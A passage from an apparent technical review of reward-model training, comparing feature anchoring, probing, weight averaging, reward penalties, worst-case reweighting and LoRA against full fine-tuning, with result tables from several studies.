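D(x, y) = (1 / dT) Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ⁰‖²,

where hₜ is the student's last-layer hidden state at token t, and hₜ⁰ is the hidden state of a frozen copy of the student from before training. The complete loss for a pair is

L = L_preference + λ[D(x, y_A) + D(x, y_B)].

The standard value of λ is 0.0001, which makes the penalty very light. The hidden states of both responses would have to move by about 7 in every coordinate to add 0.01 to the loss. The frozen copy is needed only during training, and it increased training time by about 14 percent.

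The "pretrained" features in this experiment come from chat models already trained to follow instructions, so anchoring preserves some of the effects of that training as well as those of pretraining.

### From HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful

The largest gain came when the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and was tested on Anthropic Helpful, a very different dataset. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and different people labeled the two datasets under different rules. The table also includes two rival methods that let the features change.

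| Model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1B | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Student, correct labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student was only slightly more accurate than its teacher after plain training on the teacher's labels. Anchoring raised the student's accuracy by almost 7 points, to the level it reached with correct labels and no anchoring.

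The row for correct labels counts against a simple version of the distortion view. The student trained on those labels used the same backbone and LoRA settings, and its features were free to change, yet it transferred as well as the anchored student. Freedom to change was therefore not enough to cause the failure, which also required the teacher's mistakes.

Results from the rival methods support the same conclusion. The confidence loss trains the student to favor its own prediction when it disagrees with the teacher. SEAM has the original strong model write reasons for and against each response, and the teacher uses them to choose a label. Both methods address bad labels rather than drift, and both matched or beat anchoring on Anthropic Helpful. However, they considerably lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3, while anchoring improved accuracy on both datasets.

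With the Qwen models, however, anchoring lowered accuracy on the same transfer, from 59.4 percent with plain training to 56.8 percent. A penalty a hundred times stronger lowered it further, to 54.3 percent. Training on correct labels scored 58.4 percent. Le and colleagues conclude that preserving features can't remove every mismatch between two datasets.

Across all 24 transfers, anchoring improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, with average gains of about 1.5 points on the helpfulness datasets and 0.3 on the harmlessness datasets. It improved accuracy on familiar data by 1.1 points, so the benefit was no greater on unfamiliar inputs. Under the original distortion theory, however, fine-tuning should improve accuracy on familiar data and reduce it on unfamiliar data. We would expect a general improvement if anchoring mainly stops the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

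The gains did extend to choosing among responses. Among the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored model picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for the plain one. Averaged over three training datasets, the anchored model's advantage was 2.2 percentage points.

### How much drift is best

Le and colleagues used CKA and a related measure to compare the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 with the original model. Most of the drift was in the middle and final layers, and anchoring generally reduced it. But the student with the least drift was not the most accurate.

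| Strength of the penalty (λ) | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 0.0001 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 0.001 | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.01 | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |

Even the strongest penalty was better than none, which supports the idea that plain training moved the features too far or in the wrong directions. But accuracy fell on every test as the penalty grew, so some of the movement must have been useful. The smallest penalty tested worked best, so an even lighter one might have worked better.

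The choice of layer had a less consistent effect. Applying the penalty to the middle layers instead of the last one lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 61.2 to 57.4 percent but raised it slightly on UltraFeedback, from 71.8 to 72.1 percent.

### Probing the trained features

A drift measure can't show whether the features have lost information about preferences, so Le and colleagues also tested how much of that information a new linear head could find. They froze three of the students trained on HelpSteer3, trained the same kind of probe on each with correct HelpSteer3 labels, and tested the probes on all three helpfulness datasets.

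| Features from | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71.1% | 55.1% | 69.3% |
| Confidence loss | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| Anchored training | 75.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the probe on anchored features was 4.9 points more accurate than the probe on plain features, but on UltraFeedback it was only 0.9 points more accurate. The probe on plain features learned from correct labels, yet its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 55.1 percent, barely above the 54.4 percent of the student's own head. A badly trained head is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. This is the study's best evidence that plain training damaged the features or failed to improve them.

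It is unclear which of the two happened because the study reports no probe of the untouched base model. If such a probe scored 60 percent on Anthropic Helpful, then plain training hid about 5 points' worth of information and anchoring prevented this. If it scored 55 percent, then plain training lost nothing and anchored training made new information readable. Probing an untouched model is not difficult, and *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* probed a frozen model on the HH-RLHF data.

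The probes may also have missed information. On HelpSteer3, the probe of the plain features was 4.7 points less accurate than the student's own head. If both used the same hidden states, the probe could in principle have matched that head, so its score is only a lower limit on what the features contain. The probe was also trained on HelpSteer3, so it could learn only the distinctions present in those pairs. Training a second probe on Anthropic Helpful would show whether the relevant information was still there.

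The confidence-loss features had generally drifted farther than the anchored ones, but their probe was only 1 point less accurate on Anthropic Helpful. How far the features drift therefore seems to matter less than which labels are used to train them.

### Other ways to limit training

If anchoring helped only because it made training gentler, other restrictions on training should help just as much. Le and colleagues tried four other restrictions with the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3.

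| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, LoRA rank 16 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| LoRA rank 8 | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| Early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| Weight interpolation, α = 0.75 | 75.4% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| L2-SP | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

All four helped on the unfamiliar datasets, and L2-SP beat anchoring on UltraFeedback. With a penalty ten times weaker, L2-SP reached 59.1 percent on Anthropic Helpful and 71.5 percent on UltraFeedback. This was its best average over the two datasets, about 1.2 points below anchoring's. Restricting the hidden states may be somewhat better than restricting the weights, but this comparison covers only one model and one training dataset.

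When the researchers moved further back toward the original weights by keeping only half of the LoRA update, accuracy fell to 56.8 percent on HelpSteer3 and 53.9 percent on UltraFeedback. This halfway model did little better than guessing, even though it was closer to the original than the plain student was. Similar merging failed in the image reward models described earlier, probably because the head no longer suited the features.

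Early stopping, a lower rank and interpolation each made the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 less accurate on all three datasets, so its results don't support the idea that less training is safer. Anchoring raised its accuracy from 72.7 to 76.1 percent on HelpSteer3 and from 67.6 to 72.1 percent on UltraFeedback, but lowered it on Anthropic Helpful.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels

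Le and colleagues also compared each student with a model of the same size that had trained on correct labels from the test dataset. They split the gap between the two into

gap = [A(target labels) − A(source labels)] + [A(source labels) − A(weak labels)],

where A is accuracy on the test dataset. The first bracket is what a model loses by training on a different dataset, even with correct labels. The second is the additional loss from the teacher's labels.

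For the Llama transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the three accuracies are 72.6, 61.0 and 54.4 percent. So of the plain student's 18.2-point gap, 11.7 points come from the change of dataset and 6.6 from the weak labels, with the small mismatch due to rounding. Anchoring removed all of the gap from weak labels but barely changed the gap from the change of dataset.

The averages over all 24 transfers are similar in kind but much smaller:

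| Training | Change of dataset | Weak labels | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
| Confidence loss | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 |
| Anchored | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

About four fifths of the plain students' average gap remained when the source labels were correct. Faulty data could still explain much of that remaining gap, because a dataset with correct labels may cover too few kinds of prompts and responses or apply different standards from the test data. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, come from GPT-4's ratings, while Anthropic's come from people's choices between two responses.

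But the 5.22 points can't all be attributed to the data. The models trained on correct labels were not anchored, so their features may also have been distorted, and any resulting errors would be included in the 5.22 points. Anchoring a student that learns from correct labels would show how much of that figure is avoidable, but Le and colleagues report no such model. The 1.15-point gap doesn't measure distortion alone either, since a student can learn a teacher's mistakes without damaging its features. In 9 of the 24 transfers, plain training on the teacher's labels produced a more accurate student than training on the correct labels.

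Le and colleagues describe the change between datasets as a mixture of new prompts, response styles and labeling rules, and state that their experiments do not establish drift as the sole cause of the failures. Their results show that constraining hidden states can help when labels are unreliable, but provide much less evidence that ordinary reward training, with human labels, fails because its features drift.

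### Reward models compared with their base models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on many public reward models and on chat or base models from the same families. The probes classified single responses by harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The table gives results for the easier version of the task, with two classes per quality.

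| Reward model | Average, reward model | Average, baseline | Harmlessness, reward model | Harmlessness, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 79.6% | 75.2% | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3, 8B) | 76.4% | 71.8% | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 76.2% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| UltraRM (Llama 2, 13B) | 74.4% | 73.5% | 54.5% | 78.1% |

If these baselines are the untouched models, reward training usually made the six qualities easier to read from the last layer, the opposite of a general loss. But the baselines may not be untouched. The table lists them under the names of the public chat models, while Huo and colleagues describe them in the text as trained on preference data.

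UltraRM's low score for harmlessness may reflect a failure of the probe rather than lost information. A different reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5 percent. In the harder version, which divides harmful responses into two classes, it scored 45.5 percent. These scores add up to 100 percent, as they would if the probe labeled every response "harmful" in the easy version and "harmless" in the harder one. The harmlessness probes received only about 95 updates, at a low learning rate. Li and colleagues found that a new head with so little training can miss information that is present but accounts for little of the variation.

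Huo and colleagues trained their own reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. Among these models, probe accuracy for each quality had a correlation above 0.8 with how well policies did after training against them. This is some evidence for the third claim, that missing information leads to worse judgment, although the models with more readable features had often also trained on more data.

A public GRM model based on Llama 3 averaged 76.1 percent, almost the same as FsfairX's 76.4 percent. If GRM's text loss had preserved much more information about these qualities, its average should have been higher. But the two models' training data may have differed, and the probes measured familiar qualities on familiar kinds of text.

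### Preserved features can carry unwanted values

Some pretrained features survive reward training, including some that developers might not want. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten public reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

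To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on the same pairs with the same settings. The difference between the models was widest at the start and narrowed gradually, but with about 77,000 pairs it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It faded only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. In another test, a Qwen reward model still differed from the other two even after training on 100,000 pairs.

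This persistence suggests that reward training does not quickly overwrite what a model learned before. The training was gentle, though, with a LoRA learning rate one twentieth of the one Le and colleagues used. The test also measured rewards for single words, and a bias can survive in the rewards while other features change.

GRM models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Christian and colleagues suggest that the text loss may have preserved the bias along with the useful features, although they did not train matching models without that loss. If they are right, a method that protects pretrained features also protects whatever values those features carry, and more preference data may be slower to correct those values.

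### Features that change the reward

Sparse autoencoders can show in more detail which features a reward model uses. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions, often tens of thousands, and represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Many of the directions correspond to something a person can recognize. Researchers can delete a direction and see how the reward changes.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to six layers of an older reward model based on GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. Some of the model's features tracked sensible qualities, such as staying on topic, but others were crude. The model penalized web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know". It rewarded admissions of error even when the original answer had been right, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. In one example,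 deleting the feature for "I don't know" raised a response's reward from 4.8 to 6.0. Deleting the features rarely removed the whole effect, so the model must have used other information too.

At least one of these habits probably came from the preference data. A reader counted the training pairs in which only one response contained "https://". That response was rejected in 940 pairs and preferred in 199. A reward model that learned to score responses with web addresses lower would therefore be right on about 83 percent of those pairs, so the habit can be explained without distortion.

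The author guesses that the reward model took most of its features from pretraining and learned mainly how to combine them, but calls this hypothesis unsubstantiated. Testing it would require the same analysis of GPT-J before reward training. *SteerRM* (2026) comes closer to comparing models before and after reward training. It rebuilds reward models' hidden states using autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama 3.1, then examines how well the reward models' behavior survives. The better it survives, the more of the base model's features the reward models must have kept.

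Other recent work uses the same tool for different purposes. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features in a trained reward model and uses them to choose which preference pairs to alter or remove. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained autoencoder into the reward model so developers can trace each reward to a few features. Neither purpose requires comparing features before and after reward training.

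### Where in the network drift would matter

Drift in the last layers may be less important than its size suggests. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the reward head to the hidden states of every layer in two finished 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. In Skywork-Reward, the score difference between two responses did not reach half of its final value until about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, at 64 to 78 percent, depending on the kind of preference.

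The judgment may be made in earlier layers than those that contribute most directly to the reward. Nadaf replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for the other response in the pair, then measured how much the reward changed. For a helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the component with the largest direct contribution to the reward was in the last layer, but replacing its output had almost no effect. The largest effects came from replacing outputs in the first two layers. Across three pairs, the correlation between a component's direct contribution and the effect of replacing its output averaged −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

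Three pairs per model are too few for a general conclusion, and replacing the first layer's output is close to replacing the text. Still, a small change in an early layer could affect the reward more than a large one near the head. Per-layer CKA scores, like those Le and colleagues report, show where the hidden states changed most, but finding out which changes altered the judgment would require replacing layer outputs in this way between a reward model and its own base model.

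## Whether smaller updates and weight averaging protect judgment

In Le and colleagues' tests, stopping training early, lowering the LoRA rank and moving the weights partway back to their starting values made a Llama reward model more accurate on unfamiliar data but a Qwen one less accurate. Another approach is to average several trained models, which limits the influence of any single training run. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights into one model of the original size.

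### Averaging weights

The reward models started from PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model already tuned to write summaries. A linear probe trained on that model served as the starting head for every reward model, and training then updated heads and backbones together, as in LP-FT. The runs differed in data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). Some also started from slightly earlier versions of the summarizer.

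Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. In the worked example of feature distortion, the head that started at 1 ended at 1.51 with B₁ = 1.33, and the head that started at −1 ended at −1.51 with B₁ = −1.33. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but their heads average to zero and so do their values of B₁, so the averaged model predicts zero for every input. Starting both models from the same head makes this cancellation much less likely. For the pairs of reward models that Ramé and colleagues tested, mixing the two models' weights gave an accuracy at least as high as mixing their accuracies in the same proportions, a property called linear mode connectivity.

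One explanation for the benefit of weight averaging uses a simplified model in which each run either learns a feature or misses it. Suppose a fraction p of the runs learns a certain feature. In those runs, the backbone computes the feature at strength 1 and the head gives it a weight of 1, while in the others both values are zero. Averaging the runs' predictions gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging their weights averages the backbone and the head separately, so the backbone computes the feature at strength p, the head multiplies it by p, and the feature ends up with a weight of p².

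A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength whether we average the runs' predictions or their weights. A feature that a fifth of the runs learn has a strength of 0.2 in the averaged predictions but only 0.04 in the averaged model. Weight averaging therefore favors what the runs have in common, including any shortcut they all learn. Ramé and colleagues expect an averaged model to still reward length if each of its members does. By the same reasoning, weight averaging would not undo a distortion that every run produces in the same way, and it would weaken a useful feature that only a few runs learn.

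Averaging also shortens the update. Suppose each run moves the weights by a shared step of length 3 and another step of length 4 in its own random direction. A single run then ends at a distance of 5 from the start, but the average of six runs ends only about 3.4 away. Some of the benefit could come from this shorter distance. But averaging two checkpoints from a single run helped less than averaging separate runs, so the differences between runs seem to matter too.

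### Wrong labels and reinforcement learning

Averaging two reward models had little direct effect on accuracy. It raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, from about 76 percent, on 92,000 pairs of summaries generated by unfamiliar policies.

Ramé and colleagues then reversed 25 percent of the training labels. Averaging the weights of two models reproduced up to about 6 percentage points fewer of these wrong labels than averaging their predictions. It was slightly less accurate on correctly labeled training pairs but slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. This pattern follows from the p² argument if each run memorizes wrong labels through different features. But the wrong labels lowered accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 71 percent, and weight averaging recovered less than 1 of those points in the main comparison.

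The effect on policies was much larger. A policy trained against the average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons. PaLM-L, a larger model that had also labeled the training pairs, judged these comparisons, so the result shows agreement with the source of the labels and not necessarily with people. Averaging only delayed over-optimization, and scores from a separate control reward model still collapsed as training continued. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak score.

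The single reward models also started from the linear probe, so WARM's advantage over them can't come from avoiding a randomly initialized head. That advantage is better evidence that errors specific to one training run matter, which Yang and colleagues' ensemble of three reward models also supports.

An ensemble averages its models' predictions, so every member must run on every response, and the computation grows with the number of members. For this reason, Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two models. Averaging the same two models' weights instead led to higher control scores in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. But an ensemble can combine networks with different designs and pretraining, whose weights a developer could not average. Disagreement among its members can also indicate that an input is unfamiliar, a signal that a single averaged model lacks.

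### Restraining the reward

Developers can also put the restraint on the rewards themselves. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the fact that the score difference between two responses is

r_A − r_B = ‖w‖ · ‖h_A − h_B‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the head w and the difference in hidden states. The head's length starts near 1, and in the four models they measured it was still near 1 after training. The preference loss keeps rewarding larger score differences, so the hidden states have to supply them. Over one pass through the data, the average distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew steadily, and so did its variation from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues consider this growing spread the main cause of over-optimization.

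If the head's weight vector has length 1, a reward model can predict a preference with 90 percent probability only when the two responses' hidden states are at least 2.2 apart. With a length of 10, a distance of 0.22 could be enough. Some of the drift in a reward model's features may therefore be a side effect of a short head, which fits Tomihari and Sato's results on the head's norm.

Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the rewards in each batch toward a sum of zero. For a batch of n pairs it is

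λ [ (1/2n) Σᵢ (r_A,i + r_B,i) ]².

They describe the penalty as acting against extreme rewards, with a gradient proportional to each response's own reward. But the derivative of this formula is proportional to the average reward of the batch. A pair with rewards of 10 and −10 has no penalty, while one with rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.64λ. The formula does restrain the average reward for each prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. Over many random batches, the expected penalty grows with the variation in this average from prompt to prompt. That may be why hidden-state norms varied less with the penalty than without it.

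To test generalization, they used 51,200 training examples from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the gold model. They tested new responses separately from new prompts by generating answers with four language models not used for the training data. Agreement with the gold model was generally lower for these responses than for new prompts, as in LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment. They report that the penalty gave better results than ordinary training and three other losses across the tests.

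With an 8-billion-parameter backbone and a better preference dataset, the penalty raised accuracy by more than 5 percent on the harder comparisons in RM-Bench. A policy trained with the resulting reward model had a 7 percent higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and its responses were 40 percent shorter. These gains came from changing the loss, without directly protecting the pretrained weights or hidden states.

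*reWordBench* (2025) also constrains the reward, by training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered inputs on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. The training targets a known weakness, while the next method is meant for shifts that the developer can't identify in advance.

### Training for the worst mix of pairs

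According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, many reward models with scoring heads still become less reliable when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train for the least favorable of many possible shifts. Their reward model minimizes

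max over D of E_D[−log σ(r_A − r_B)], where D is within distance ρ of the training data.

In practice, D is a reweighting of the current batch, and ρ is the share of the total weight that can move from one pair to another. In a batch of 16 pairs, each pair normally has a weight of 0.0625. With ρ = 0.2, the pair with the highest loss has a weight of 0.2625, the three easiest pairs have a weight of zero, and the fourth easiest has slightly less weight than usual. With ρ = 1, only the hardest pair has any weight.

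They trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with settings taken from Yang and colleagues, including rank-32 LoRA. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| ρ | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, reasoning | Mistral 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 77.6% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 78.8% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 66.4% |

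Gemma did best at a moderate setting, but its gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard errors, and Mistral did not gain. Reasoning accuracy rose by 4.6 points, while accuracy on difficult chat fell by 2.5. On HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, ρ = 0.2 changed Gemma's accuracy by less than 1 point.

Faulty labels could explain why high settings do harm. A mislabeled pair tends to have a high loss, so a method that concentrates on the hardest pair in each batch will often train on a mistake. Instability could also explain the harm. The Gemma figures are averages of five runs, but in Mandal and colleagues' more detailed Gemma results, the average at ρ = 1 was 73.4 percent, slightly above ordinary training.

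### LoRA and full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), whose title is the usual summary of LoRA, compared it with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in that comparison at ranks of 16 and 64. A rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

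Later work weakened both parts of the summary. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025; also described by Alderete and colleagues) trained LoRA to nearly the same accuracy as full fine-tuning on six classification tasks. Although LoRA's updates are low-rank, they added new dominant directions to the weight matrices, almost at right angles to the pretrained ones, and these directions caused forgetting.

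Alderete and colleagues question whether LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. They trained two models with 400 million parameters, an encoder (which reads text in both directions) and a decoder (which reads from left to right), to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The encoder had a new, randomly initialized head, as reward models do. At the usual learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2.1 points more accurate than LoRA on the encoder. When they chose both learning rates by the same search, LoRA reached 84.4 percent accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 84.1 percent.

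LoRA also did not protect against a high learning rate. At five times the usual rate, the LoRA encoder's validation accuracy fell to 68.0 percent, while the fully trained encoder still reached 83.2 percent. If a comparison uses an unsuitable learning rate for LoRA, readers can easily mistake the effect of that setting for a limit of the method.

The next table includes tests on unfamiliar prompts, all at the usual rates. WildJailbreak contains synthetic attempts to get around safety rules, and ToxicChat contains prompts from real users. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that a model classified as unsafe.

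| Model and output | Training | Familiar prompts | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new head | LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, new head | All weights | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, written verdict | LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, written verdict | All weights | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
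| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | All weights | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% |

Full fine-tuning changed about fifty times as many weights as LoRA, yet it did better on every unfamiliar test in the first two pairs of rows. If smaller updates protected judgment, we would expect the opposite, although better learning rates might have narrowed the gap. The training target mattered more on the decoder. Training it to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy on WildJailbreak by 11 to 13 points. The reason came too late to affect the verdict, so training on it must have helped by changing what the model learned. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help LoRA on familiar prompts, so the longer target alone doesn't explain the gain there.

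Results for policies are mixed too. In *AdaMame* (2026), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 60.6 percent accuracy after supervised training with LoRA and 59.2 percent after full fine-tuning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies against three versions of a reward. With full fine-tuning, the policies scored from 0.296 to 0.330, depending on the reward, but with LoRA all three scored 0.295. A limited update may therefore keep a policy from benefiting from a better reward.

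### Small reward models and frozen layers

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tried both kinds of restriction on reward models built from encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters. One was to freeze the lower layers, on the theory that they hold general knowledge of language. The other was DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and applies the low-rank update to the direction. The models read two responses together and filled in a blank with the number of the better one. This worked better than adding a new classification head.

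The larger model, trained with DoRA, scored 91.2 percent on RewardBench's reasoning category, close to the 90.6 percent of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. However, the small models were given both responses at once, which the benchmark's standard procedure does not allow. Pan reports that DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning, but gives no accuracy for the fully fine-tuned model and does not separate the effects of DoRA, frozen layers and other settings. The best models for chat and safety did not use DoRA. The reasoning result shows that a small update can produce a strong reward model, but not that it preserves judgment on unfamiliar inputs. In the image reward models described earlier, LoRA and training fewer layers preserved only slightly more visual understanding.

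Pan also averaged the weights of the chat, reasoning and safety models, but the result did not do well in all three areas. WARM's models had all learned the same task from the same data, so they had much more in common for averaging to preserve.

A penalty can also keep all of a network's weights close to their starting values. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) trained a reward head together with all the weights of a 551-million-parameter language model, using an L2-SP-type penalty. They wanted to keep the model's ability to write text, but did not freeze it because its existing hidden states were probably not the best ones for computing rewards.

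### What the main studies trained

Most of the detailed tests of language reward models on unfamiliar inputs used frozen backbones or LoRA. The next table groups the main tests by which weights they trained.

| Weights trained | Study | Backbone parameters | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only; LoRA | Sun and colleagues | 2 billion | Small models on stored features against LoRA |
| Head only; LoRA | Yang and colleagues, main tests | 2 billion | Frozen features, ordinary training and GRM |
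| None; LoRA | Clymer and colleagues | 30 billion | Directions in frozen features against LoRA |
| LoRA | Le and colleagues | 8 billion | Plain against anchored training |
| LoRA | *APLOT* | 2 billion | Preference loss with and without an adaptive margin |
| LoRA | Mandal and colleagues | 2 and 7 billion | Ordinary against worst-case loss |
| Some layers; DoRA; all weights | Pan | 0.15 and 0.4 billion | Various settings, not tested separately |
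| All weights | Ramé and colleagues | Not stated | Single models, ensembles and averaged weights |
| All weights | Razin and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | Three ways to read out the reward |
| All weights | Yang and colleagues, further test | 8 billion | GRM against an existing reward model |
| Head only; whole backbone | *GRAM* | 3 and 8 billion | Frozen against trained features, among others |

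Only *GRAM* gives figures for the same linear head on a frozen and a fully trained language backbone, and only for training on 400,000 pairs. The table has no such comparison for a few thousand pairs, where the distortion view predicts the most harm. The LoRA experiments can't substitute for one because they may understate the harm from full fine-tuning, or overstate it if LoRA adds disruptive directions of its own, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found.

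## Whether preference-tuned policies lose robustness

The distortion argument applies less directly to policies than to reward models, because a policy keeps its pretrained unembedding matrix during preference tuning instead of getting a new head. That matrix already fits the pretrained features, while the distortion theorem assumes a starting head far from the right one.

Many methods also penalize divergence from the starting model. In RLHF, developers usually train the policy π to maximize J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model. Yang and colleagues derived GRM's text loss from this objective. The KL term effectively subtracts β ln(π/π_ref) from each response's reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

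The penalty can be weak. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.05, which subtracts only 0.35 from the reward of a response that has become 1,000 times more likely. If the starting model gives two responses the same probability and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the policy that maximizes J produces the higher-reward one about 22,000 times as often. The penalty also applies only to the probabilities of responses to training prompts, so hidden states and behavior on other prompts can still change.

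PPO can also reintroduce a random head, because it trains a value function to predict the reward a response will earn. Kirk and colleagues attached a randomly initialized value head to the policy's backbone, so the head's errors could change features that the policy uses. They froze the first 80 percent of the layers to save computation, which also limits this effect. GRPO avoids the problem because it compares each response's reward with a group average instead of training a value function.

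### Early results on unfamiliar prompts

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised tuning on example responses, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model, all using LLaMA 7B. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They also trained models to follow instructions and tested them on two less familiar sets of instructions, the harder of which required several connected steps. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output was better than a reference.

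On summaries of both Reddit posts and news, best-of-16 did best, RLHF second best and supervised tuning worst. Performance fell by about the same amount for all three when the text changed from Reddit posts to news. On instructions, RLHF did best and best-of-16 second best. RLHF's performance fell much less than supervised tuning's on the multi-step instructions, but about as much on the easier unfamiliar set. These results give no sign that RLHF made policies less robust than supervised tuning did. They don't show whether either method removed something the pretrained model had, because the comparison didn't include that model.

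The advantage on news is also less certain than it looks, because human raters did not show the same preference in a check on 25 articles. They preferred the RLHF summary and the supervised summary to the reference equally often, 30 percent of the time each. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 percent of the time and the supervised summary 8 percent of the time.

The reward model itself seems to have handled the change from Reddit to news well. Its accuracy fell from 75.8 percent on Reddit summaries to 71.6 percent on news summaries, but agreement between human annotators was also about 4 points lower on news. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news because the supervised model wrote worse summaries, not because the reward model chose badly among them. This reward model had 80 percent of its layers frozen. In a small test on three weaker reward models,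 freezing lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but all three were close to chance.

RLHF clearly reduced diversity. In a parallel experiment with OPT models, Kirk and colleagues measured how much 16 summaries of the same post differed in meaning. At 6.7 billion parameters, the score was 0.45 after supervised tuning and 0.06 after RLHF. A stronger KL penalty lowered both diversity and quality, which is surprising because the penalty pulls the policy toward a more diverse model.

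### Preference tuning under domain shift

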